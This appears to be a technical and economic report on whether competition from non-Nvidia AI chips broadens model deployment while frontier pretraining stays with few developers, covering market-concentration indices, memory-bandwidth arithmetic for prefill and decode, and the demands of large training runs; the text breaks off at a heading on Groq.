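# Whether competition in inference chips spreads AI deployment while frontier pretraining stays concentrated

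## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which is matrix multiplication. A developer first uses thousands of these chips for weeks or months to train a model. The same chips, or others, then run the finished model every time somebody sends it a question. Nvidia is the largest supplier of chips for both training and running models. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists the designs that have won real deployment: the graphics processors (GPUs) of Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, a wafer-sized chip from the start-up Cerebras, and the chip of Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025.

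Much of the competitors' business is in running models, and little is in training the largest ones. One reading is that cheaper and more plentiful chips for running models will let many more organisations host and adapt strong models, while the few developers with the largest clusters continue to do the most expensive training. This reading combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

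### One model from pretraining to use

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek documented both its V3 model and R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, so they are a convenient example.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a very large body of text. Training does this by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for any one token. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts its training data at roughly 22 tokens per parameter, or nearly 15 trillion tokens. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3. Frontier pretraining means a run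 at or near the largest scale that any developer uses at the time. V3's run was well short of that scale. DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million, while Grogan cites an estimate of about $500 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025.

A freshly pretrained model continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes its behaviour or adds a skill. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on worked examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. The model generated many attempts, called rollouts, at problems mostly in mathematics and programming. An automatic check scored the rollouts, and training made the successful kinds more likely. Generating rollouts is the same operation as answering users, so reinforcement learning involves a good deal of inference, although it is usually classed as training.

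DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. It fine-tuned much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's answers.

Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to produce output. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer token by token (decode). An open-weight model is one whose parameters are published, so others can download and run it within the terms of its licence. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are open-weight models, as are the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released in August 2025.

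An operator is an organisation that runs a model on computing capacity it owns or rents, whereas a user buys answers from someone else's service. A hospital that rents a server and runs R1 on it is an operator, but if it pays OpenAI by the token, it is a user. An operator has more control than a user. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), providers sell access mainly as inference and not as weights, so they can set serving priority, speed and eligibility in ways that outsiders cannot easily observe. An operator need not own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

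### Four propositions and what would count against them

"Rival chips" here means accelerators that compete with Nvidia's for buyers or renters, mainly those from Groq (until the licence), Cerebras, Amazon and AMD. The claim divides into the parts below.

1. Rival chips gain business mainly in inference.
2. Their competition cuts the price, or raises the supply, of serving, fine-tuning and distillation.
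3. The benefit reaches more operators, not only more users.
4. Frontier pretraining stays with few developers.

Proposition 1 would be weakened if rival chips were used for frontier pretraining or failed to gain ground in inference, and there is some evidence of both. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it also rents out and has begun to sell, so on a strict reading of the definition a rival chip has been used for frontier pretraining for years. AI Central's *Some Assembly Required* describes a Chinese laboratory that, by October 2026, had pretrained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model without the Western chip supply chain. Nvidia's share of the inference market has grown to 74 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site. The proposition can still hold, because it concerns where the rivals' business lies and not whether they are beating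 Nvidia, but the figure is a reason not to read "gain" as "displace".

The rivals' recent designs lean towards inference. Google split the eighth generation of its TPU into one chip for large-scale pretraining and another for inference. In December 2026, Amazon announced a version of its Trainium chip for decode alone. It replaces HBM, the large memory stacked beside the processor in most accelerators, with SRAM, which is smaller, faster and built into the chip. Ordinary Trainium3 chips handle prefill and the new ones handle decode. HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports that, according to Amazon, this set-up runs the company's own 1.1-trillion-parameter model at 2,200 tokens per second, up from 400.

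Proposition 2 is a causal claim, and falling prices alone cannot establish it, because Nvidia's own chips are improving too. Reporting from Amazon's cloud conference in *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck writes that servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips deliver two and a half times the inference performance of their predecessors. The useful comparison is therefore between today's prices and the prices that Nvidia's improvements and better software would have produced without competitors. If models that run only on Nvidia hardware had become cheaper as fast as the rest, and Nvidia's margins had held, competition would be a poor explanation of the price drop.

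Supply is a separate difficulty. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, performs about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into an accelerator, and that three firms make all the HBM. When packaging is the bottleneck, an AMD or Trainium chip packaged in place of an Nvidia chip adds little to the world's total supply. SRAM designs at least do not depend on the supply of HBM. Proposition 2 also covers fine-tuning and distillation, which both include training steps that a chip suited only to inference cannot perform.

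Evidence against proposition 3 would include a rise in the number of tokens sold while the number of organisations running models stayed flat, or new capacity going straight to a handful of developers. Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Renting weakens this as evidence against the proposition, because a firm that rents capacity from these companies can still be an operator. Hardwareluxx's *Amazon plant Verkauf von KI-Chips* reports, for example, that customers can use Trainium only through Amazon's cloud until outside sales begin in late 2027. A firm that rents Trainium and loads its own model counts towards proposition 3, but one that calls a model hosted by Amazon does not.

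Epoch AI finds that frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though they may capture a much larger share within a few years. It is still unclear who will use the rest. At a smaller scale, the free program llama.cpp lets people run models on their own machines and lets hardware makers outside the cloud GPU market get their devices to run them too. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how these gains still depend on accelerator software such as Nvidia's CUDA and on platforms such as Hugging Face that distribute model weights.

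The usual explanation for proposition 4 is cumulative advantage. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a version in which access to computing power yields better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for the next round of infrastructure. The proposition would be weaker if newcomers completed training runs at the largest scale, or if the number of developers within, say, a factor of ten of the largest run grew year after year. Chip counts are a weak substitute for run counts. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, but inference took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

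A cheap model that matches the best ones on tests might make proposition 4 less important without refuting it, because exclusive access to the largest training runs would be less of an advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) tracks the gap between the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens.

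*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an older argument for why propositions 3 and 4 can both hold. It describes two effects of more efficient computing. The access effect is that a developer with a moderate budget can reach a capability that was previously out of its range. The performance effect is that the developer with the largest budget applies the same improvement to more spending, so it has reached more advanced capabilities by the time the smaller developer catches up. The argument concerns training, but cheaper inference similarly helps both a newcomer that hosts an open-weight model and OpenAI.

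### Few chip suppliers and few developers

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that few companies supply the chips, or that few companies develop the leading models. The usual yardstick for either is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of participant i as a fraction of one. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

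In a hypothetical industry, one chipmaker has 90 per cent of sales and ten developers do equal amounts of frontier pretraining. Over the next four years, three rivals build good inference chips, and hundreds of companies buy them to host open-weight models. Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier run rises until eight of the ten developers can't afford one.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers' shares (%) | 90, 10 | 40, 30, 20, 10 |
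| Supplier index | 8,200 | 3,000 |
| Developers' shares of frontier pretraining (%) | ten with 10 each | 70, 30 |
| Developer index | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| Operators | 20 | 400 |

Supplier concentration has fallen by more than half while developer concentration has risen almost sixfold, and neither index measures the twentyfold growth in operators. A hypothetical market could just as easily show the reverse, with a single chipmaker selling to forty developers of equal size.

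The supplier index depends on what each source counts. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, which alone puts the index at about 7,400 or higher. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power shipped between April and June 2026, which appear in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*, give Nvidia 62.5 per cent, Google 25.4, Amazon 4.6, AMD 4.1 and Huawei 3.2. Squaring and adding those shares yields about 4,600. Both results are far above 1,800. On Epoch AI's count, most of the competition comes from Google, while Amazon and AMD together hold less than 9 per cent.

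For developers, Akimitsu gives an index of only about 490 in 2025 and concludes that models are the least concentrated layer of the industry. The index is calculated from the number of "frontier models" each organisation released, 164 in total, so a developer that releases five modest models counts for more than one that releases a single enormous one. It is therefore little evidence for or against proposition 4, which would require weighting each developer by the FLOP of its pretraining.

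The index is different again when market shares are measured by use. Akimitsu finds an index near 1,150 for July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity. For inference services as a whole, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while the cost of frontier training rose steeply. This is the closest match to the invented case in real data. The paper classes the 2026 value as "moderately concentrated", but it uses the threshold of 2,500 that the American agencies abandoned in 2023. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated.

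### Two opposed readings

Grogan argues that inference hardware is the main area of competition. Pretraining is a large cost that a developer pays once per model generation, while inference costs recur for as long as anyone uses the model. Open-weight models have caught up with commercial ones for most tasks, and R1 did so at about a thousandth of the $5–10 billion that Anthropic's chief executive had projected for frontier training runs by 2025–2026. Capability also no longer tracks the size of pretraining. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it because of later stages of training. If strong weights are free and interchangeable, the remaining scarce resource is hardware that runs them cheaply. Grogan takes Nvidia's deal with Groq, reportedly worth $20 billion, as a sign that Nvidia agrees. On this view, proposition 4 may be true but matters little.

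The argument relies heavily on the cost of R1, and the comparison is uneven. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million covers the final training run of V3 but excludes earlier research and experiments, the kind of work that used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. With GPT-5, one developer found a better use for its computing power than a bigger pretraining run, but this doesn't show that a developer without such power could have done the same. Grogan expects Nvidia, which sells to everyone, to win the hardware contest, so his reading does not particularly support the idea that rivals will end its dominance.

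Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, examine new training methods that cut the communication between chips, often by a factor of as much as 500, and so might let scattered groups pool their hardware. They still expect hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, to keep their lead, because large companies can use any method that helps small groups and can also afford costly parts such as fast memory, which often makes up nearly half the price of the most advanced chips. This is an argument for proposition 4. They also cast doubt on proposition 3, arguing that releasing a model's weights does not amount to large-scale diffusion because running the model at scale takes specialised computing power that most actors cannot afford.

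Grogan agrees with Kryś and colleagues that anyone who wants to use open weights at scale first needs accelerators, but they disagree about how many organisations can afford them. Much cheaper inference would weaken the second objection of Kryś and colleagues, which concerns who can run a model. It would not weaken their first, because the large companies can buy the cheaper chips too.

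## Why more kinds of chip can generate text than can pretrain a large model

Generating text and pretraining a model both consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which every accelerator can do. The two jobs differ in how much data must fit in memory, how fast the chip must fetch it, how many chips must work in step and how often the software changes. Some chips generate text very well but have far too little memory for a training run. Others have suitable hardware for both jobs and mainly lack the software for pretraining.

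The examples below use Ergo, the open-weight model that Amazon used to demonstrate its decode chip and that has 1.1 trillion parameters. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that 55 billion of these parameters are active for any one token.

### Prefill and decode, step by step

A large language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both consist mainly of matrices of weights, also called parameters.

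During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the prompt, say 10,000, together, one layer at a time. It fetches each matrix from memory once and applies it to all 10,000 tokens. The attention part also computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the chip stores in the KV cache because later tokens will need them. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the serving program picks one as the first token of the answer.

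Decode feeds that token back into the model. The token passes through every layer alone, adds its keys and values to the cache, reads those of all the earlier tokens, and yields the second token. The model can't start on the third token until the second is known, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes through the model, and the chip has to read the weights again on each pass. Serving programs can reduce the number of passes with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. The arithmetic below assumes one token per pass.

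### The bandwidth limit on decode

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from memory per second. Whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits a chip's speed depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads.

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Suppose the chip works on a batch of B conversations at once, and the model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its N weights for every token. One decode pass then takes 2NB FLOP. If a weight occupies b bytes, the chip reads Nb bytes, and N cancels:

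arithmetic intensity = 2NB / Nb = 2B / b

With 8-bit weights (b = 1), a single conversation gives 2 FLOP per byte, and 100 conversations give 200.

The other half of the comparison is the chip's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. According to Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS' new AI chip, Trainium3*, Trainium3 performs 2.52 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) on 8-bit numbers and reads 4.9 terabytes per second, so it can do about 514 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Serving one conversation with a dense model would use 0.4 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Arithmetic and memory reads take equal time when 2B/b equals 514, at a batch of 257. Adding a conversation barely slows the others until the batch reaches that size, after which the chip has no spare arithmetic and every extra conversation slows the rest.

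The same calculation applies to the chips in Nvidia's current platform. Tom's Hardware gives the figures for the Rubin GPU in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) and for the Groq 3 LPU in *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026). The Groq 3 LPU is the first chip to result from the licence Nvidia took from Groq.

| | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak petaFLOPS | FLOP per byte | Break-even batch, dense model |
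|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 | 2.52 (8-bit) | 514 | 257 |
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB HBM | 22 | 50 (4-bit) | 2,273 | 568 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 1.23 (8-bit) | 8 | 4 |

The two articles give different figures for the LPU's bandwidth, 80 and 150 terabytes per second. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because 256 chips at 150 terabytes per second come to about 38 petabytes per second, close to the 40 that NVIDIA (2026) lists for a rack of 256.

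These are also peak rates, which real programs seldom reach. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports tests in which Trainium3 reached its peak HBM bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs did not manage. Amazon's engineers helped validate those experiments.

For prefill, the number of prompt tokens takes the place of B. A prompt of 10,000 tokens gives 20,000 FLOP per byte with 8-bit weights, about forty times Trainium3's ratio, so arithmetic is the limit and faster memory would hardly help. Arithmetic also limits most of the work on a busy server running a dense model, where the operator can batch hundreds of conversations. The common shorthand that training needs arithmetic and inference needs bandwidth is therefore wrong in both cases. Operators choose where to run between the two limits by setting the batch size. A larger batch makes each token cheaper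 but slows each user's answer.

### Experts and stored context

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Xie and colleagues report that each token in Ergo uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. At 4 bits per weight, a token in a single conversation needs 27.5 GB of weights instead of the full 550 GB.

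The saving shrinks in a batch, because different conversations call on different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, the share of experts that at least one conversation needs is

1 − (1 − 8/256)ᴮ

which is 64 per cent for 32 conversations and 96 per cent for 100. The chips then read nearly the whole model on every pass, yet each expert works on only B/32 tokens on average. Trainium3's break-even batch for the expert layers rises from 257 to about 8,200, and Rubin's to about 18,000. Decode therefore stays limited by bandwidth at far larger batches than in a dense model, and most large models of the past two years have been mixtures of experts.

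The KV cache works against large batches too. Weights serve every conversation in the batch, but each conversation has a cache of its own, and the chip has to read it on every pass. The size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention units that run in parallel within a layer. Take a hypothetical model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 8-bit numbers. It stores 131 kilobytes per token, so a coding session of 100,000 tokens takes up 13 GB. A hundred such sessions take up 1.3 TB, more than all of Ergo's weights at 8 bits. Because the cache grows in step with the batch, a bigger batch does not raise the arithmetic intensity of attention at all. A server with long conversations can thus run short of arithmetic in one part of a layer and of bandwidth in another.

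Model designers have responded by making the cache smaller. Ergo uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and three of every four layers look back only over a window of recent tokens. The limited window alone would cut the hypothetical 13 GB to little more than 3 GB. Chipmakers are also working to reduce the cache's memory use. Hardwareluxx's *AWS stellt SRAM-Chip vor und hebt Leistungsziele an* (2026) describes a compression method in the coming Trainium4 that needs about 70 per cent less memory for the cache, with no loss of quality in Amazon's own tests. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* describes the same result as a cache 3.5 times smaller.

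### HBM and SRAM designs

HBM holds hundreds of gigabytes per accelerator, but every byte has to move from the memory stack to the processor. SRAM avoids that transfer, but each bit takes several transistors, which use chip area that could have held more arithmetic circuits.

The Groq LPU is an extreme case of trading memory capacity for bandwidth, with nearly seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU and less than a five-hundredth of the memory. At 8 bits, Ergo's weights come to 1.17 TB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. They would fill about 2,300 LPUs, or nine racks, leaving no room for users' KV caches. Five Rubin GPUs have enough memory for the same weights. Groq's previous chip had less than half as much memory as this one, and Tom's Hardware calls capacity the design's long-standing weakness because even medium-sized models needed large numbers of chips.

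Cerebras gets more SRAM into one device by keeping the silicon wafer whole, while chipmakers normally saw a wafer into dozens of processors. Data can then move between parts of the wafer without leaving the silicon. The company rates its third-generation wafer, from 2024, at 44 GB of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Fifteen of them could hold Ergo's 4-bit weights. Each wafer would handle a few consecutive layers, and only the intermediate results for each token would have to pass between wafers.

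The LPU's break-even batch is about four tokens. Above that, arithmetic limits its speed and its extra bandwidth goes unused, so at large batches a GPU with forty times the arithmetic does far more work. SRAM therefore does more to speed up responses for each user than to make tokens cheap. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has in mind a premium price, $45 per million tokens, for the service that its LPU racks make possible. An operator who wants to run an open-weight model as cheaply as possible may gain nothing from that service.

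### What Trainium3SR can hold

Amazon's decode chip belongs to the same family, but reports disagree about its memory. In one sentence, Hardwareluxx reports 512 GB of SRAM for the chip and 41 petabytes per second of bandwidth for a whole system. HeadTopics, in a condensed version of an article from The Register, reports both figures for the system.

The name probably caused some of the confusion. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) uses "Trainium3SR" for a chip, while Dotson's *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026) uses it for a system that combines ordinary Trainium3 chips with new SRAM chips.

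The 512 GB must be the total for the system, because a full Cerebras wafer holds 44 GB and fitting 512 GB on one chip would take about as much silicon as a dozen wafers. Amazon's usual Trainium3 system has 144 chips. If the new system had the same number of SRAM chips, each would hold about 3.6 GB, seven times as much as a Groq LPU. It probably has more chips than that, or several pieces of silicon per chip.

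On this reading, one Trainium3SR system has four times the SRAM of an LPU rack and nearly the same bandwidth. It is still slightly too small to hold Ergo, whose 4-bit version takes up 626 GB. That is more than the 550 GB that 1.1 trillion weights would need at exactly 4 bits, because the format adds scaling factors and such files usually keep some layers at higher precision. According to the Korea Times, Ron Diamant, the chip's architect, explained that a group of chips holds the entire model. For Ergo, that group probably spans at least two systems.

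We can use the arithmetic above to estimate how much of Ergo's rise from 400 to 2,200 tokens per second is due to bandwidth. Five Trainium3 chips have just enough memory for the 4-bit weights. Together they read 24.5 terabytes per second, so at 27.5 GB per token they cannot exceed about 890 tokens per second for one user, which makes 400 believable. Reaching 2,200 would take at least 60 terabytes per second. Thirteen Trainium3 chips provide that much, and a full set of 144 provides more than ten times as much. According to Computertrends, Amazon says HBM cannot generate tokens beyond a certain speed, but the total bandwidth of many HBM chips is plainly not the obstacle.

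A better explanation is the time chips take to exchange data. To use the bandwidth of many chips for one token, the operator has to split each layer among them, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* gives the delay between chips in a 144-chip system as just under 10 microseconds. At 2,200 tokens per second, each token has 455 microseconds, which about 45 such exchanges in a row would use up, leaving no time for computing. A model with several dozen layers can need more than 45 exchanges per token. Faster memory allows fewer chips to share each layer, and chips designed for low latency shorten each exchange.

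Serving a large model quickly depends on the links between chips as well as on memory. An LPU rack has 640 terabytes per second of bandwidth between its chips, and each Rubin GPU has links of 3.6 terabytes per second to its neighbours. A start-up that builds a fast chip with poor links could serve small models well but do badly with a large one such as Ergo.

### Why different chips now share one answer

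When the same chips do both prefill and decode, a long prompt can delay other users. Prefill for a 100,000-token document keeps the arithmetic units busy, which stalls answers already being generated. Operators can avoid this by assigning some machines to prefill and others to decode, even if all the machines are identical, and can change the ratio as prompts or answers get longer. AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026) describes Dynamo, a free program from Nvidia that directs each stage to suitable hardware and sends returning users to the machines that already hold their context. All the large cloud companies have adopted it.

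Once the stages run on separate machines, the operator can buy a different chip for each. In Amazon's system, the Trainium3 chips send the KV cache over the network to the SRAM chips after prefill. The transfer takes little time compared with the work it saves. The 13 GB cache of the hypothetical coding session would take 0.13 seconds to send over a 100 GB per second link, with one transfer per answer.

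Nvidia's arrangement divides the work more finely, by splitting decode itself. Nvidia says Rubin GPUs continue to run attention while the LPUs run the feed-forward and expert layers, although news reports usually describe the GPUs as doing prefill and the LPUs as doing decode. The split makes sense because the KV cache grows with every conversation and needs the capacity of HBM, while the expert weights stay the same size, so engineers can place them in SRAM in advance. Each expert also processes few tokens at a time. With Ergo's proportions, a batch of 128 conversations gives each expert four tokens on average, which is the LPU's break-even point. A Rubin GPU would need a batch more than a hundred times as large to break even. The drawback is that every token has to travel between the two kinds of chip in every layer.

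Nvidia claims that GPUs and LPUs together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models. According to Tom's Hardware, the baseline is Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation of GPU, running alone. Part of the gain must therefore come from the newer GPUs, so the figure does not isolate SRAM's contribution.

These pairings also limit how much an SRAM chip can increase competition, because it needs a second chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity and HBM. The LPU is paired with an Nvidia GPU.

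### One step of pretraining

Pretraining repeats a single step hundreds of thousands of times or more. At the start of each step, the operator divides a batch of text, often millions of tokens, among many copies of the model. Each copy is usually so large that it is spread over many chips.

In the forward pass, every copy runs its share of the text through all the layers, much as in prefill. It predicts the next token at every position and compares the predictions with the actual text. Unlike a server, it must keep each layer's intermediate results, called activations, for the next stage.

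The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would change the error. At each layer, the chip uses the weights to carry the error back to the layer below and separately computes the gradient for those weights. Each of these two steps takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass.

The copies then exchange and average their gradients, because each processed different text and they must all apply the same update to stay identical. Finally, the optimizer updates the weights, which must finish before the next step begins. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the weight.

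The rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token follows directly, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Training on D tokens takes as much arithmetic as running the finished model over 3D tokens. Both formulas leave out the attention between tokens, which adds noticeably to the arithmetic when texts are long. Amazon has not said how much text it used to train Ergo. Training a model of that size on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as training DeepSeek's V3. Users would have to put 60 trillion tokens through the model before inference had used as much arithmetic as training. The same amount of arithmetic would take more chip time in inference,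 since decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

The two workloads differ more in memory. For each parameter, a standard training set-up keeps a 16-bit weight (2 bytes), a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes), a 32-bit master copy of the weight (4 bytes) and Adam's two 32-bit averages (8 bytes). The total is 16 bytes per parameter, including the parameters of experts that a particular token doesn't use.

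| For 1.1 trillion parameters | Serving at 4 bits | Training at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Memory before cache or activations | 0.55 TB | 17.6 TB |
| Trainium3 chips to hold it | 4 | 123 |
| Rubin GPUs to hold it | 2 | 62 |
| Groq 3 LPU racks to hold it | 5 | 138 |

Activations take additional memory during training. Operators can discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass, but this requires up to a third more arithmetic.

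A system of 144 Trainium3 chips and a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs each have 20.7 TB of HBM, so either could hold the training state of a model as large as Ergo. The SRAM chips could not hold it at any sensible cost. Cerebras gets around this in training by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. This suits training because each batch contains enough tokens to keep the wafer busy for a while with each weight that arrives. In decode, with one token per conversation, the wafer would be idle nearly all the time while weights were transferred.

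Memory capacity therefore explains why the LPU and Amazon's SRAM chip are confined to inference, but not why Trainium3 and AMD's GPUs, which have plenty of HBM, are also used mostly for inference.

### Keeping thousands of chips in step

Being able to hold the model is only the minimum requirement for pretraining it. Amazon says a Trainium3 system of 144 chips peaks at 362 petaFLOPS at 8 bits. If training used 40 per cent of that, one system would take nearly 18 months to complete the 20-trillion-token run. Nine systems, or about 1,300 chips, would finish in two months. A run with a hundred times as many FLOP would need about 130,000 chips to finish in the same time.

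As chips are added, communication takes up more of each training step. If each of the nine systems holds one copy of the model and each step uses 16 million tokens, computing takes about 4 seconds per step. The 16-bit gradients amount to 2.2 TB, and with the usual method of averaging, each chip has to send about 30 GB. Over a link of 50 GB per second, this takes 0.6 seconds, most of which can overlap with the backward pass. If 100 systems share the same batch, computing falls to less than 0.4 seconds per step, but each chip still has to send about 30 GB, so the network takes longer than the arithmetic. Larger batches help up to a point, after which the model learns less from extra text in each step. The training methods that Kryś and colleagues examine reduce this communication by exchanging less data or exchanging it less often.

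When a model is generating text, the chips that hold one copy of it need fast links to each other, but copies answering different users don't need to exchange data. An operator can therefore double its capacity by installing a second set of machines in another city, with another make of chip.

A chip failure also disrupts pretraining more than it disrupts text generation. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 1,300 loses one every day and a half, and a cluster of 130,000 loses one every 20 minutes. Since all the copies of the model advance together in training, one failed chip can halt the entire run until the operator replaces it and reloads the last saved state. When a chip fails in a server that generates text, only the users of that copy are interrupted, and their next requests go to other copies.

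A faulty chip can also keep running but return slightly incorrect numbers, which may damage a training run for days before anybody notices. eTeknix reprints Amazon's statement that its training system for Ergo was "bitwise deterministic", which means that repeating a step gives the same result down to the last bit, so engineers can check a suspicious step by rerunning it. The system also made useful progress 96 per cent of the time. Results like these require not only the chip but also network equipment, monitoring and recovery software that people have tested together at scale. A new supplier has few opportunities for such testing before it has a large customer.

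### A fixed model and a moving target

Serving a finished model is a well-defined task for software engineers. They write fast routines, known as kernels, for each kind of operation in the model, and they can check the results against those of a GPU. The kernels remain useful for as long as the model is in use, and everyone can use one team's work. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Ergo launched with support in vLLM and SGLang, two free serving programs. Groq's approach depends on the model staying fixed. Its compiler plans every movement of data before the program starts, which removes delays but leaves little room for changes while the program runs.

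Researchers preparing a pretraining run try many versions of a layer, drop most of them and may still be changing the model shortly before the final run. Even a small change can require new code for the chip. For example, most open models since Meta's Llama use SwiGLU in their feed-forward layers, but Ergo uses the square of max(0, x), which saves a matrix multiplication. Xie and colleagues know of no other leading open model that does this. To serve Ergo, a chip needs one new kernel, for the function. To train it, the chip also needs a kernel for the derivative, and both must run fast enough for researchers to test whether the idea is any good. Mistakes are also harder to find in training. A faulty kernel in a server visibly changes the model's answers, but one in a training run may only make the model learn slightly worse, which researchers could mistake for a flaw in the idea itself.

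Nvidia's CUDA software supports nearly everything a researcher might try. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argued in December 2025 that CUDA's advantage comes less from Nvidia's own engineers than from the millions of outside developers who have added to it.

Trainium's history fits this account. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, write that it has long been good at inference and poor at research training, because inference code changes slowly and research code needs a broad range of functions. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which used to run on Trainium only through an intermediate layer. That layer collected operations and ran them later, and it did not support PyTorch's own tools for spreading a model over many chips. Researchers had to insert special commands throughout their programs. The new version runs ordinary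 PyTorch code, in principle after changing only the word that names the device. Chen and Patel tried it for some weeks and liked it, but they hit several bugs and judged it far less mature than CUDA.

Software is a temporary barrier for chips with HBM, unlike memory capacity for SRAM designs. Amazon runs automated tests on up to 80,000 processor cores to find faults before customers do, and AI coding agents are speeding up its progress. The same tools are available to AMD and any other chipmaker that can pay for them.

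For now, more kinds of chip are used for inference than for pretraining. Chen and colleagues run the same inference benchmark, a replay of real coding-agent sessions, on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium3 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Trainium3 had lower costs than every other chip except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Amazon nevertheless pretrained Ergo on large clusters of GPUs and used Trainium only afterwards, for part of the later training and for serving. The team built its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months, so it may have chosen GPUs because of the schedule or which chips were available, not because Trainium3 was incapable of the work.

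## What the rival chipmakers have sold, to whom and for which work

Nvidia's competitors have signed orders far larger than anything they have delivered, and a handful of AI developers and cloud companies placed most of them. Cerebras expects revenue of about $950 million in 2026 but holds orders worth $26.1 billion, which would take 27 years to fill at that pace. Revenue is the better guide to which chips customers already use, because the orders depend on whether the supplier can deliver. Large contracts often give the size of an order as the machines' electricity supply, in megawatts or gigawatts, without stating the number of chips.

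### Groq after the licence

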